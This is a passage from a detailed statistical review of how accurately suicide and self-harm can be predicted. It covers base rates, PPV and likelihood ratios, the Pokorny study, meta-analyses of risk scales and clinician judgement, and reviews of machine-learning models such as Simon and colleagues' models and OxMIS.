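A model can have a high negative predictive value (NPV) even if it identifies none of the patients who die by suicide. *Pokorny's complaint* (Nielssen, Wallace and Large, 2017) describes a 1991 study of 1,906 patients with mood disorders, 46 of whom died by suicide. The researchers' model classed none of the 46 as high risk. Its NPV must still have been above 95% (own calculation), because nearly 98% of the patients did not die by suicide.

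### What psychologists knew in the 1950s

*Detection of Suicidal Patients* (Rosen, 1954) already used suicide as an example of the limits on predicting infrequent events.

In *Antecedent probability and the efficiency of psychometric signs, patterns, or cutting scores*, Meehl and Rosen (1955) applied the argument to psychological tests in general. They proposed that a test is efficient only if it leads to more correct decisions than the base rate alone would. According to *Equating Inverse Probabilities in Implicit Personality Judgments*, they also noticed that colleagues tended to treat a test's sensitivity as if it were its PPV. For example, a clinician might reason that because most people who die by suicide have a certain sign, most people with that sign will die by suicide.

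The model for deaths after mental health visits fails Meehl and Rosen's standard. Flagging the top 5% of visits classified about 95% of all visits correctly, whereas flagging none would have classified about 99.97% correctly (own calculations). But the standard treats a missed death and an unnecessary conversation as equally serious mistakes, and few clinicians would agree with that. It is a much better test of whether a model's predictions are usually right than of whether the model is worth using.

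The argument reappeared when researchers tested predictions on patients. In *Prediction of suicide in psychiatric patients*, Pokorny (1983) gave the low base rate as one reason he couldn't identify the individuals who would die by suicide. Murphy (1984), in *The Prediction of Suicide*, called the statistics of rare events an "inexorable constraint" that produces unacceptable numbers of false positives. He still thought that clinicians could recognise people at increased risk, and that diagnosis and treatment could prevent suicides. Seyedsalehi and Fazel, who defend suicide risk models, also accept that the PPV for an outcome as rare as suicide will be low at any threshold.

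Vanderplas and Vanderplas disagreed. In *Multiple-Versus Single-Index Predictors of Dangerousness, Suicide, and Other Rare Behaviors*, they argued that the problem arises only when a prediction relies on a single index. In their example, with a base rate of 100 per 100,000, a rule that combined three variables identified 70% of the people with the outcome and wrongly flagged nobody.

By Bayes' rule, a model with 100% specificity has a PPV of 100% however rare the outcome is, because it produces no false positives. Combining variables can therefore solve the problem of low PPV in principle, but only if it raises specificity almost to 100% while the model still identifies a reasonable share of the people with the outcome. The model for suicide deaths after mental health visits combined 43 predictors. When it flagged the top 1% of visits, its specificity was 99.0% and its sensitivity was 23%.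 It therefore flagged about 1,000 of every 100,000 visits, and about six of those flags were correct (own calculation).

### How accurate would a model have to be?

Fanshawe and Fazel calculated the LR+ a model would need at a base rate of 1%. The table adds the base rates for attempts and deaths after mental health visits (own calculations, rounded).

| PPV wanted | LR+ needed at a base rate of 1% | LR+ needed for attempts (0.62%) | LR+ needed for deaths (0.027%) |
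|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11 | 18 | 410 |
| 25% | 33 | 53 | 1,230 |
| 50% | 99 | 160 | 3,700 |

Simon and colleagues' models had an LR+ of 9 to 10 when they flagged the top 5% of visits, and the pooled values in Spittal and colleagues' review were between 6.5 and 9.9. A PPV of 10% for attempts is therefore nearly achievable. For deaths, even a PPV of 10% would need an LR+ about 40 times higher.

Fanshawe and Fazel also expressed the requirement as a relative risk, here the risk among flagged people divided by the risk among everyone else:

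relative risk = (PPV − sensitivity × base rate) / [base rate × (1 − sensitivity)]

For a PPV of 50% at a base rate of 1%, the people a model flags must have at least 50 times the risk of those it doesn't flag. This relative risk must be 99 if the model identifies half the people with the outcome, and 246 if it identifies 80% of them (own calculations). The researchers cite a review that tentatively suggested the best machine-learning models might achieve the equivalent of an odds ratio of 12. They add that medical research rarely finds effects of the size needed.

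Suppose a clinic wants its model to identify half of the suicides that follow mental health visits, and wants half of the model's flags to be correct. A suicide follows 27 of every 100,000 visits, so the model has to flag 13 or 14 of those 27. It can then wrongly flag only 13 or 14 of the other 99,973 visits, which is a false positive rate of about 0.0135%, or a specificity of about 99.987% (own calculation).

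We can convert this into an AUC by assuming, as in the earlier calculation, that the scores follow two bell curves of equal spread. The threshold must be 3.64 standard deviations above the average score for visits not followed by a death. Half the visits followed by a death must score above the threshold, so their average score equals it. The two averages are therefore 3.64 standard deviations apart, and the AUC is Φ(3.64 / √2), or about 0.995. Identifying 80% of the deaths with the same PPV would require an AUC of about 0.999.

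The required AUC of 0.995 depends on the shape of the score distributions. If scores for visits followed by a death were one and a half times as spread out as scores for other visits, an AUC of about 0.98 would be enough (own calculation). The required specificity would be 99.987% in either case.

To have a high PPV, a model would also have to flag very few visits. If a clinic flags 5,000 of every 100,000 visits and only 27 of the 100,000 are followed by a suicide death, the PPV can't be higher than 27 in 5,000, or 0.54%, even if the model ranks every visit perfectly. The real model achieved 0.26%, about half the maximum. For attempts, the maximum was about 12% and the model achieved 5.4%. The low PPV is therefore partly due to flagging 5% of visits, and raising the threshold to flag fewer is one possible response.

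Spittal and colleagues explain that a high positive likelihood ratio (LR+) usually requires a specificity of at least 97%. Raising the threshold to reach that specificity is likely to leave sensitivity low, so the model would miss most of the people with the outcome.

Bryan's example of a nearly perfect scale, which Teismann and colleagues quote, shows how much the threshold matters. The scale has 99% sensitivity and 99% specificity. In a group where 20,000 people per 100,000 die by suicide, its PPV is 96%. In the general US population, where he uses a rate of 13 per 100,000, its PPV is 1.3%, so about 99 of every 100 flags would be wrong. If the scores of people who die by suicide and people who don't each followed a bell curve, the scale would have an AUC of about 0.9995, and a much stricter threshold would give a high PPV and still identify half of the deaths (own calculation).

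One published model appears to be an exception to the low PPVs. Spittal and colleagues' review lists a 2023 model of death by suicide within 90 days with a PPV of 13.9% and an LR+ of 853. Three other models in the review predicted the same outcome over the same window in large samples of US mental health visits, and their LR+ values were between 7 and 13. Until this difference is explained, the 2023 result is weak evidence that such accuracy is possible.

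### Too few deaths to learn from

Rarity also makes it harder to build an accurate model, which is the other half of Fanshawe and Fazel's "double whammy". If a risk factor doubles a 1% risk and half of the population has it, researchers would need more than 5,000 people to have a 90% chance of detecting its effect. If only 10% of the population had it, they would need more than 14,000.

Those figures are for one risk factor, and a model usually has many. A common rule of thumb is that the data should include at least ten people with the outcome for each factor that researchers examine. With fewer, a model can easily fit chance patterns. Fanshawe and Fazel give two examples that fall far short of this. A US study examined 2,978 risk factors with 222 suicide attempts, and a hospital study examined 272 with 33 suicides.

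Simon and colleagues had only 1,240 suicide deaths from 20 million visits, or about four for each of their 313 candidate variables (own calculation), and they divided those deaths between two models. Their statistical method shrinks the weight of weak predictors, which reduces the risk of fitting chance patterns. The only model that showed a slight sign of doing so was the one for deaths after primary care visits, which had the fewest events.

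Larger databases can include more suicides, but they tend to record broad demographic and clinical facts and miss short-term changes in a patient's symptoms. Fanshawe and Fazel expected more complex methods, such as machine learning on national datasets, to bring an incremental improvement at best.

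## How well do questionnaires, risk scales and clinicians identify who will attempt suicide?

Psychiatrists were trying to predict suicide with questionnaires and rating scales decades before health systems had electronic records to analyse. Their results are the baseline that newer models have to improve on.

### Pokorny's 4,800 patients

For *Prediction of suicide in psychiatric patients*, Pokorny studied 4,800 consecutive admissions to the psychiatric wards of a US veterans' hospital. Staff rated the patients on a wide range of instruments, including most of those previously linked to suicide. Many items correlated with later suicides and attempts. Pokorny then tried to identify which patients would attempt or die by suicide, using single items, scores that combined related items, and formulas that weighted many items. Every method missed many cases and flagged far too many other patients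 to be workable.

Nielssen and colleagues give the counts for a combination of risk factors that put 803 patients in a high-risk group. The follow-up lasted five years.

| | Died by suicide | Did not die by suicide | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| High risk | 30 | 773 | 803 |
| Lower risk | 37 | 3,960 | 3,997 |
| Total | 67 | 4,733 | 4,800 |

The PPV was 3.7%, and more than half of the suicides were in the lower-risk group. High-risk patients still died by suicide at four times the rate of the others. The LR+ was 2.7 (own calculation), but with a base rate of 1.4%, there were 26 false positives for every true positive.

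Pokorny was willing to miss half of the suicides, but he objected to the false positives. The tests of his time would label up to a quarter of patients as likely to die by suicide, when only 1% to 5% would. Ten years later he reanalysed the data with logistic regression, which suits a yes-or-no outcome better, and still found too many false positives.

### Reviews of risk scales

Pokorny's result was typical. Large, Kaneson and colleagues (2016), in *Meta-Analysis of Longitudinal Cohort Studies of Suicide Risk Assessment among Psychiatric Patients*, pooled 37 studies in which researchers sorted patients into high-risk and lower-risk groups and counted suicides. Of the 315,309 people studied, 3,114 died by suicide. The odds of suicide were 4.8 times as high in the high-risk groups. Over an average of 63 months, 5.5% of high-risk patients and 0.9% of lower-risk patients died by suicide. The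 pooled sensitivity was 56% and the specificity 79%, which Teismann and colleagues used in their estimates for patients leaving hospital.

Newer studies did no better than older ones. The pooled odds ratio was 4.9 in samples from before 2000 and 4.6 in later ones. Combining several risk factors also seemed to add little, because the pooled odds ratio was similar to those that earlier meta-analyses found for single factors such as self-harm, depressed mood and hopelessness.

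Odds ratios in individual samples ranged from 1.02 to 37, and the average is probably too high. Small studies with weak results seemed to be missing from the literature, and when Large and colleagues adjusted for this, the average fell to 3.2. Where a study reported several thresholds, they also used the one with the highest proportion of suicides in the high-risk group. Treatment may have lowered the average by preventing some suicides among high-risk patients.

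Runeson, Odeberg and colleagues (2017) assessed each scale separately in *Instruments for the assessment of suicide risk*. They set a minimum standard of more than 80% sensitivity and more than 50% specificity, and excluded 14 of the 35 studies they found for high risk of bias. None of the 15 instruments in the remaining studies met the standard. The table shows six of them, with the LR+ added (own calculation).

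| Instrument | Outcome | Patients | Sensitivity | Specificity | LR+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beck Hopelessness Scale | Suicide | 5,932 | 89% | 42% | 1.5 |
| Scale for Suicide Ideation (worst point) | Suicide | 3,701 | 80% | 78% | 3.6 |
| Suicide item of the PHQ-9 | Suicide | 84,418 | 80% | 70% | 2.7 |
| Suicide Intent Scale, after self-harm | Suicide | 2,719 | 76% | 49% | 1.5 |
| Manchester Self-Harm Rule | Suicide attempt | 29,772 | 97% | 20% | 1.2 |
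| SAD PERSONS | Suicide attempt | 2,972 | 15% | 97% | 5.0 |

The Manchester Self-Harm Rule, a short checklist for emergency departments, missed only 3% of the patients who made another attempt, but it did so by flagging about 85% of all patients. Its PPV was about 36% in a group with a base rate of 32% (own calculations). SAD PERSONS, a checklist named as a mnemonic for its risk factors, missed 85% of attempts, although its flags were more informative than any others in the table.

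Two scales narrowly missed the standard. The worst-point version of the Scale for Suicide Ideation, which asks about the time when a patient's suicidal thoughts were strongest, and the PHQ-9 item both had a sensitivity of 80%. Those estimates came from only 30 and 46 suicides, so the true sensitivity could be well above or below the standard. Runeson and colleagues acknowledge that the standard's cut-offs were arbitrary. The standard is also a poor guide to the PPV, because a scale that only just met it would have an LR+ of 1.6 (own calculation).

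The choice of scale can also change a patient's category. Runeson and colleagues cite a Finnish study in which four instruments for identifying suicidal thoughts showed poor agreement when used on the same depressed patients.

*Predicting suicidal behaviours using clinical instruments* (Carter, Milner and colleagues, 2017) pooled the PPV across 70 studies, which contained 128 evaluations of psychological scales, biological tests and scales derived from statistical models. The pooled PPV was 5.5% for suicide, 26.3% for self-harm and 35.9% for self-harm and suicide combined.

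The 5.5% includes biological tests, such as measuring a breakdown product of serotonin in spinal fluid. For psychological scales alone, the PPV for suicide was 3.7%, almost exactly Pokorny's figure. In the 16 evaluations with a low risk of bias, the PPV for self-harm (with or without suicide) was 16.1%. About 16% of people who go to hospital after self-harm do so again within a year, so a flag in these better studies gave a clinician almost no information about a patient's risk. Carter and colleagues concluded that no instrument was accurate enough to use in deciding who gets treatment.

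A later review, *Tools to Detect Risk of Death by Suicide* (2022), calculated likelihood ratios for the instruments in 30 studies. Most instruments had a positive likelihood ratio of 2.0 or less and a negative likelihood ratio of 0.5 or more. The negative likelihood ratio is the factor by which a score below the cut-off multiplies the odds of the outcome, so such a score usually left a patient with at least half the original odds of suicide.

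A few instruments did much better in emergency departments, psychiatric wards and prisons. The screen version of the Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale had an LR+ of 10.3 (95% confidence interval 6.3 to 16.8) for suicide in the three months after patients left an emergency department, about the same as for Simon and colleagues' models. But according to *Beyond risk*, an article on hospital admission for suicidal people, large US and Swedish studies in emergency settings found that the Columbia scale barely distinguished patients who later had the outcome from those who did not. Even if the 10.3 is right, the PPV for suicide after mental health visits would be only 0.28% (own calculation).

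### Why scales can have a higher PPV than models

Carter and colleagues' pooled PPV of 5.5% for suicide is about 20 times the 0.26% of Simon and colleagues' model for suicide deaths after mental health visits. This difference doesn't show that the older tools are better, because researchers usually tested the scales on psychiatric inpatients or people who had already harmed themselves, and often followed them for years. The average follow-up in Large and colleagues' review was about five years, compared with 90 days for the model.

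The spinal fluid test had a pooled PPV for suicide of 21.1%, the highest of any biological test in Carter and colleagues' review, but an average of 17% of the patients in its six studies died by suicide. The studies were small, and five of them lasted more than a year. About 0.5% of psychiatric inpatients usually die by suicide in the year after discharge. Raising the probability from 17% to 21.1% takes an LR+ of only about 1.3, and a test with that LR+ would have a PPV of about 0.7% over a year in ordinary inpatients (own calculations).

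Carter and colleagues show how the same mistake, comparing a PPV with the base rate from a different group of patients, can make a scale look useful for predicting self-harm. In studies of psychiatric inpatients, the pooled PPV was 27%. Normally 6.5% of inpatients self-harm in the year after discharge, and using that base rate would imply an LR+ of 5.2. But 17.9% of the patients in those studies self-harmed, so the real LR+ was about 1.7.

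A fair comparison of scales and models requires the same base rate and a similar threshold. If scores are normally distributed with equal variance among people who die by suicide and those who don't, a scale with a sensitivity of 56% and a specificity of 79% has an AUC of about 0.75, compared with 0.861 for the model. At a specificity of 95%, the scale would identify about a quarter of the suicides and have an LR+ of 4.9. Its PPV for suicide within 90 days of a mental health visit would then be 0.13%, half the model's PPV (own calculations).

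Even this comparison probably favours the model, because high-risk patients are harder to tell apart than a mixed group of outpatients.

### Clinicians' own judgement

Rejecting scales doesn't stop clinicians from sorting patients by risk. Woodford, Spittal and colleagues cite a survey of 32 UK hospitals in which 41% of emergency departments and 69% of mental health services used unvalidated forms written by local staff. Elsewhere, clinicians may rely more on their own judgement. Any model for clinical use therefore has to compete with these methods.

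In *Accuracy of Clinician Predictions of Future Self-Harm*, Woodford and colleagues pooled eight evaluations of clinicians' unaided judgement, covering 22,499 predictions. The clinicians included emergency staff, mental health nurses, trainee psychiatrists and psychiatrists. Most of the evaluations involved patients in general hospital emergency departments, 13% to 17% of whom harmed themselves again within six or twelve months.

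Clinicians' high-risk ratings had a pooled sensitivity of 31%, a specificity of 85% and a PPV of 22%. Among patients not rated as high risk, 11% went on to self-harm or attempt suicide. Patients rated as high risk were therefore about twice as likely as the others to do so, but clinicians missed more than two-thirds of the patients who self-harmed or attempted suicide.

The PPV was between 20% and 25% in seven of the eight evaluations, and the eighth had only 52 patients. It hardly depended on the share of patients clinicians flagged. Trainee psychiatrists rated 8% of patients as high risk and had a PPV of 23%. In an evaluation that counted moderate and high ratings together, clinicians flagged 66% of episodes and the PPV was 22%. These were different groups of patients, but if clinicians' ratings had ranked patients well, we would expect the stricter threshold to have a clearly higher PPV.

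The PPV of clinicians' predictions may be underestimated because clinicians act on them. If a patient is rated as high risk, gets good care and does not self-harm, the rating counts as a false positive even though it may have been right. Woodford and colleagues considered how large this effect could be. In five trials of cognitive behavioural therapy, the most effective treatment they found, 31.2% of patients who received it repeated self-harm, compared with 41.1% of those who did not. If every high-risk patient had received this therapy and benefited as much, the PPV would have been about 32% without it instead of 22% (own calculation), so most high-risk ratings would still have been wrong. The real effect was probably much smaller, because many patients never attend the hospital aftercare they are offered.

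### Clinicians and models on the same patients

*Prediction of Suicide Attempts Using Clinician Assessment* (Nock, Millner and colleagues, 2022) compared clinicians' estimates with other sources of information on the same patients. The study recruited 1,818 adults who came to the emergency department of Massachusetts General Hospital with psychiatric problems. Before each patient left, the clinician in charge estimated the patient's chance of attempting suicide within one month and within six months, in steps of ten percentage points. The patients spent about 25 minutes on a tablet, answering 67 to 97 questions and taking two reaction-time tests. An algorithm also scored their health records.

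The researchers tracked later attempts through the records and follow-up surveys of the patients. After adjusting for patients who didn't respond, they estimated that 12.9% attempted suicide within a month and 22.0% within six months. They built the models on 70% of the sample and tested them on the other 30%.

| Information used | AUC at one month | AUC at six months |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician's assessment | 0.67 | 0.60 |
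| Health records | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Patient's answers | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| Patient's answers and health records | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| All three | 0.78 | 0.78 |

The clinicians had the lowest AUC at both times. Nock and colleagues call their assessments "little better than chance", which is fair for an AUC of 0.60 but harsh for 0.67. The standard errors were 0.03 to 0.05, so the small advantage of health records over clinicians could be due to chance. The advantage of the patients' own answers at six months is much too large to be explained that way. A shorter version with 20 questions and the health records did almost as well as the full questionnaire, with AUCs of 0.77 and 0.78.

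The comparison was slightly unfair to the clinicians because the researchers asked them to estimate the likelihood of an attempt without treatment, but then counted attempts among patients who may well have been treated. The study also excluded patients who were too psychotic, intoxicated or cognitively impaired to consent, and about 40% of participants did not complete the one-month survey.

*Using Machine Learning Models to Improve Clinicians' Assessments of Suicide Risk* (Nonacs, 2025) describes a much larger study in the same hospital system. Kate Bentley and colleagues analysed routine assessments of 89,957 patients by 2,577 clinicians at 12 hospitals. Each clinician asked about suicidal thoughts, plans and behaviour and about risk and protective factors, then rated the patient's risk as minimal, low, moderate or high. Bentley and colleagues also trained machine-learning models on all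 87 items in the assessment form. The outcome was an emergency visit within 90 days with a diagnostic code for a suicide attempt.

The AUCs and base rates below are from the study. We calculated the PPVs by assuming two bell curves of equal spread and a threshold with 95% specificity.

| Setting | Base rate | Clinicians' AUC | Models' AUC | Clinicians' PPV (calculated) | Models' PPV (calculated) |
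|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outpatient | 0.12% | 0.77 | 0.87 | 0.7% | 1.1% |
| Inpatient | 0.79% | 0.64 | 0.79 | 2.0% | 4.7% |
| Emergency department | 2.40% | 0.60 | 0.76 | 4.6% | 11% |

Both clinicians and models were best at ranking outpatients by risk, but their PPV was lowest in this group because so few outpatients attempted suicide. The model with the lowest AUC would have ten times the PPV of the model with the highest AUC.

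Within each setting, the models' AUC was 0.10 to 0.16 higher than the clinicians'. The models used only information that the clinicians had recorded, so the improvement came from how the models combined it. Some of the improvement may be because the clinicians' rating had only four levels, which left many patients tied, whereas a model can give almost every patient a different score.

The true PPVs are probably higher than those in the table, since health records miss many attempts. In the study, 2.4% of emergency patients had a recorded attempt within 90 days, while 12.9% of patients in Nock and colleagues' smaller study made one within a month. Some of this difference must come from asking patients directly, although everyone in the smaller study also had psychiatric problems.

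A rating in a medical record may also not be a clinician's best prediction. Tran, Luo and colleagues followed 7,399 patients for 180 days after a suicide risk assessment at an Australian health service. In *Risk stratification using data from electronic medical records better predicts suicide risks*, they report that a model built on the records predicted risk better than the service's 18-point checklist. Staff had to complete the checklist when a patient entered care, every 91 days and at discharge, mainly to show for legal reasons that someone had considered the risk of suicide. It is easier for a model to outperform a form like this than a careful clinician, though health systems do now use such forms.

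## What have reviews of statistical and machine-learning models found?

Nock and Bentley's teams showed that models can rank patients better than clinicians do, but both teams worked in a single hospital system. Reviews of the wider literature mostly report similar accuracy but reach different conclusions about whether it is high enough for use in clinics.

### High AUCs with PPVs below 1%

Belsher, Smolenski and colleagues (2019) screened 7,306 abstracts for *Prediction Models for Suicide Attempts and Deaths* and kept 17 cohort studies, which follow a group of people and count outcomes. The studies covered 64 models and more than 14 million people in five countries. The review was urgent because developers were already preparing models for use in the US Department of Defense, the Department of Veterans Affairs and Kaiser Permanente, a large US health system.

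Most of the models had an overall accuracy of 0.80 or more, but most of those predicting death by suicide had a PPV of 1% or less. Whiting and Fazel give the full ranges.

| | Death by suicide | Suicide attempt |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.59 to 0.86 | 0.71 to 0.93 |
| Sensitivity | 6% to 94% | 11% to 96% |
| PPV | less than 0.1% to 19% | 0% to 78% |

Belsher and colleagues also simulated the use of the models in health systems, based on suicide rates from whole populations. The PPV stayed very low under a variety of assumptions. The simulations produced a very large number of false positives, according to *Suicide Prediction Modeling*, a summary by the US Suicide Prevention Resource Center.

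A simple version of the simulation shows why changing its assumptions made so little difference. In the US, about 14 people per 100,000 die by suicide each year. At that rate, a model with 50% sensitivity and 95% specificity would have a PPV of 0.14%. Raising sensitivity to 100% would only double the PPV to 0.28%. Raising specificity to 99% instead would cut false positives by four-fifths, but the PPV would still be only 0.7% (own calculations).

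Belsher and colleagues concluded that the models' "accuracy of predicting a future event is near 0" and that the models weren't ready for clinical use. The first claim fairly describes the PPV for deaths, but it doesn't distinguish a flag that carries no information from one that indicates a tenfold increase in a very small risk, as in Simon and colleagues' model for deaths.

Whiting and Fazel objected that the review left out calibration and negative predictive value. They also disputed the generally high quality ratings it gave the studies, because the rating tool was designed for studies of diagnostic tests. Of the ten studies that predicted death by suicide, only one reported both calibration and the number of events for each variable.

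Their other main objection was that the review didn't compare the models with clinicians. They cite a ten-year survey of psychiatric services in England and Wales, in which clinicians had rated more than three-quarters of the patients who died by suicide as at low or no risk at their last contact, a sensitivity below 25%. But we can't calculate a PPV from the survey, because it covers only people who died and doesn't show how many other patients clinicians rated as high risk.

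A later review, *Meta-analysis of the strength of exploratory suicide prediction models*, included clinicians' predictions as well as statistical ones. Its pooled results suggested that models would identify fewer than half of the patients who die by suicide and wrongly flag more than one in ten of the others. In the cohort studies, about 34 of every 35 flags were likely to be false positives, a PPV of about 3%.

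### What 53 studies show at a single threshold

Spittal and colleagues searched eight databases up to 30 April 2025 for studies of machine-learning models. They classed penalised regression, which Simon and colleagues used, as machine learning. The 53 studies they included analysed 35 million records and 249,000 cases of suicide or self-harm. They counted only suicide deaths and self-harm treated in hospital, and excluded self-reported outcomes.

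The review excluded 48 studies that didn't report enough to work out the numbers of true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives. When a study reported several thresholds, the review used the 95th percentile. It also used the longest follow-up, which gives the most optimistic PPV, and the best-fitting model. These choices mostly favour the models.

The table shows the pooled results for cohort studies. We recalculated the NPVs from the negative likelihood ratio (LR−) because the published NPVs for self-harm and the combined outcome are lower than the NPV of a model that flagged nobody. This is impossible when the LR− is below 1, because unflagged patients then have lower odds of the outcome than the group as a whole.

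| | Suicide | Self-harm | Suicide or self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of estimates | 12 | 20 | 7 |
| AUC | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Sensitivity | 45% | 46% | 46% |
| Specificity | 95% | 95% | 93% |
| LR+ (95% credible interval) | 9.9 (3.8 to 21.9) | 9.4 (5.6 to 14.8) | 6.5 (3.6 to 11.0) |
| LR− | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Base rate assumed | 0.7% | 2.1% | 1.6% |
| PPV | 6% | 17% | 9% |
| NPV, recalculated | 99.6% | 98.7% | 99.0% |
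| NPV if the model flagged nobody | 99.3% | 97.9% | 98.4% |

At the self-harm base rate of 2.1%, 210 of 10,000 patients would harm themselves. The model would flag about 97 of them and miss about 113, and it would wrongly flag about 490 others (own calculation).

The AUC for self-harm was much higher (0.93) in case-control studies, which compare people who have had the outcome with selected people who haven't, but this design tends to overestimate accuracy.

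The PPV of 6% for suicide is too optimistic for most clinics because it was calculated from a base rate of 0.7%. Nine of the 12 studies behind it had base rates of 0.8% or less, and most of those were 0.1% or lower. The other three had base rates of 4.7%, 5.0% and 8.4%. One followed people who had already attempted suicide. The other two, both Danish, added a sample of the general population to the cases, so their base rates depended on how many people the researchers sampled. Averaging the base rates on the scale that Spittal and colleagues used, with equal weight for each study, gives 0.7% for all 12 studies and 0.1% without those three. With a base rate of 0.1% and the same LR+, the PPV would be about 1% (own calculations), in line with what Belsher and colleagues found.

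The AUC of 0.69 for suicide also needs caution because it doesn't fit the other pooled results. If the scores of people who died by suicide and of everyone else followed bell curves of equal spread, an AUC of 0.69 would mean a sensitivity of 17% at 95% specificity, but the pooled sensitivity was 45%. To fit both figures, the scores of people who died by suicide would have to be about two and a half times as spread out as everyone else's (own calculations). Spittal and colleagues list counts at one threshold among the data they extracted, but not the studies' reported AUCs, so the pooled AUC appears to have been estimated from a single point on each study's curve, which is less reliable than using the whole curve.

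Pooling also hides large differences between models. In a study of 108,276 psychiatric patients aged 18 to 39 in Sweden, 3.7% died by suicide or harmed themselves within 90 days, and the model had an LR+ of 14 and a PPV of 35%. In a study of 16,835 patients of an American Indian health service in the US, 1.9% harmed themselves within 90 days. The model in this study had an LR+ of 1.3 and a PPV of 2.5%, so flagged patients were only slightly more likely to harm themselves than patients overall.

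Spittal and colleagues concluded that the models are not accurate enough for screening or for allocating treatment. They compared the models with 12 established principles for a screening programme. The models met one (researchers adequately understand how common the condition is and whom it affects) and partly met another (there is an agreed response to a positive result). They objected to using the models to allocate treatment because more than half of the people who go on to self-harm or die by suicide would be below the threshold, while most of the people above it would receive an intervention they may not need.

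They also set a demanding standard for the PPV, considering it high enough to be clinically useful only with an LR+ of at least 50 and a base rate of at least 6.5%, or an LR+ of at least 20 and a base rate of at least 16%. These minimums give PPVs of about 78% and 79%, so even the 66% that they calculated for repeat self-harm at an LR+ of 10 was not enough.

Their claim that the models are no better than traditional risk scales is harder to defend. The PPVs are similar, but they come from groups with different base rates. The pooled LR+ for suicide was 9.9, about twice the 4.9 we estimated earlier for risk scales at the same specificity.

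In *Can machine learning predict non-suicidal self-injury?*, Wen, Luo and Wang (2026) reviewed models of a more common outcome. They pooled 12 studies with 33,366 participants and found an AUC of 0.83 for models that combine several algorithms, close to the usual AUC for models of suicide attempts and deaths. But about 11% of US adolescents report self-harm without suicidal intent in a year, and at that base rate a model with an AUC of 0.83 and 95% specificity would have a PPV of about 49% (own calculation, assuming normally distributed risk scores with equal variance in people with and without the outcome). The review let each study define prediction, so some of the models may detect current self-injury rather than forecast it.

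### Ranking and calibration in 167 models

Seyedsalehi and colleagues included any model with statistically derived weights, whether or not it used machine learning, and didn't pool the results. They assessed how well each model ranked patients and whether its predicted probabilities were accurate. They also looked for external validations, which test a finished model on a different group of people from the one used to build it.

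Researchers had externally validated only 14 of the 167 models (8%), some of them more than once. Of the 29 validations, 26 used US data. The validation AUCs ranged from 0.60 to 0.86, with a median of 0.81, compared with a median of 0.82 when the models were first developed.

The small drop is encouraging, but the two medians describe different sets of models. Researchers probably choose promising models to validate, so the other 153 might do worse in external validation. The overall median also depends on which outcomes the models predict. In external validation, the median AUC was 0.85 for models of a combined outcome (self-harm or suicide), 0.76 for suicide and 0.73 for non-fatal self-harm.

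Complex models had no clear advantage. Seyedsalehi and colleagues found a median AUC of 0.82 both for models with more candidate variables than people with the outcome and for models with fewer. *Meta-analysis of the strength of exploratory suicide prediction models* reports that machine-learning studies used about four times as many risk factors as other studies. After adjusting for whether a study used machine learning, the number of risk factors was no longer related to the strength of prediction.

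### Probabilities that are too high

Researchers assessed calibration for only 15 of the 167 models (9%) during development, and in nine of the 29 external validations. Many of the other models are probably poorly calibrated because of how their developers handled the rarity of the outcome.

The developers of 41 models rebalanced the training data to make the numbers of people with and without the outcome more even. In one example, about one person in 125 died by suicide, and the researchers weighted the data so that the two groups counted equally. A model trained this way predicts risk as if half the group had the outcome, so someone with an average risk of 1 in 125 could get a predicted probability of about 50% (own calculation). The developers of only one of the 41 models corrected the probabilities afterwards. According to Seyedsalehi and colleagues, recent studies have found that rebalancing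 makes models strongly overestimate risk without improving how well they rank people by risk.

Calibration also varied among the models tested on new patients. A 2017 model by Walsh and colleagues for suicide attempts within 30 days had extremely poor calibration in both validations that checked it, although an adjustment improved it in one. Simon and colleagues' two models for suicide attempts had good calibration in one validation, but slightly overestimated the risk for higher-risk patients. In another health system, their model for attempts after general medical visits underestimated the risk until researchers adjusted it.

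Simon and colleagues' models for suicide deaths were less accurate at the highest scores, where the predicted risk for the top 0.5% of visits was two to four times the observed risk. A clinic would be most likely to act on those visits, so it would need to correct the probabilities before using them, though it could still use the ranking.

### Only five adequate models

Seyedsalehi and colleagues used a checklist for prediction models to judge the risk of bias, meaning the chance that flaws in a study's design or analysis distorted its results. They rated the risk as high for the development of all 167 models and for 27 of the 29 external validations. In 180 of the 196 developments and validations, researchers evaluated performance incompletely or inappropriately, usually because they hadn't checked calibration properly. Too few people had the outcome in 151, and 129 had problems with missing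 data.

Spittal and colleagues used a different checklist and reached a similar conclusion about quality, rating only three of the 53 studies they reviewed at low risk of bias. The published AUCs are probably too high on average, because 63% of the model developments did not fully account for overfitting, although a high-risk rating doesn't mean a result is wrong.

Other people also can't check most of the models, because only 28 of the 167 were published in enough detail to calculate a patient's risk.

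Seyedsalehi and colleagues judged that five models had adequate ranking and calibration in external validation. Simon and colleagues built four of them, and the fifth is OxMIS, the model for people with severe mental illness. The evidence is strongest for OxMIS because the only two validations at low risk of bias tested that model.

### OxMIS and its relatives in new patients

OxMIS uses 17 facts about a person with a schizophrenia-spectrum or bipolar disorder, including age, sex, earlier self-harm, recent treatment and whether a parent died by suicide. The model adds up fixed weights for these facts and converts the total into a probability of suicide within 12 months. The weights came from 58,771 Swedish patients, 494 of whom died by suicide (*The prediction of suicide in severe mental illness*).

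Sariaslan, Fanshawe and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting suicide risk in 137,112 people with severe mental illness in Finland*, applied the same weights to everyone aged 15 to 65 whom Finnish services diagnosed with these disorders over 22 years. Within a year of a randomly chosen episode of care, 1,475 (1.1%) died by suicide. The AUC was 0.70, compared with 0.71 in Sweden.

The predicted and observed risks differed by 0.2 percentage points on average, which is small in absolute terms but nearly a fifth of the average risk. The gap reached 11.4 points among the 1,780 people (1.3%) with a predicted risk above 5%. The OxMIS online calculator never shows a risk above 5%, and when Sariaslan and colleagues applied the same cap, the largest gap fell to 0.5 points.

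At a threshold of 1%, OxMIS had a sensitivity of 59% and a specificity of 70%. Of the people at or above the threshold, 2.1% died by suicide within the year (the PPV), compared with 0.6% of those below it. The higher-risk group therefore had about three and a half times the risk of the rest (own calculation), but about 98% of that group did not die by suicide within the year.

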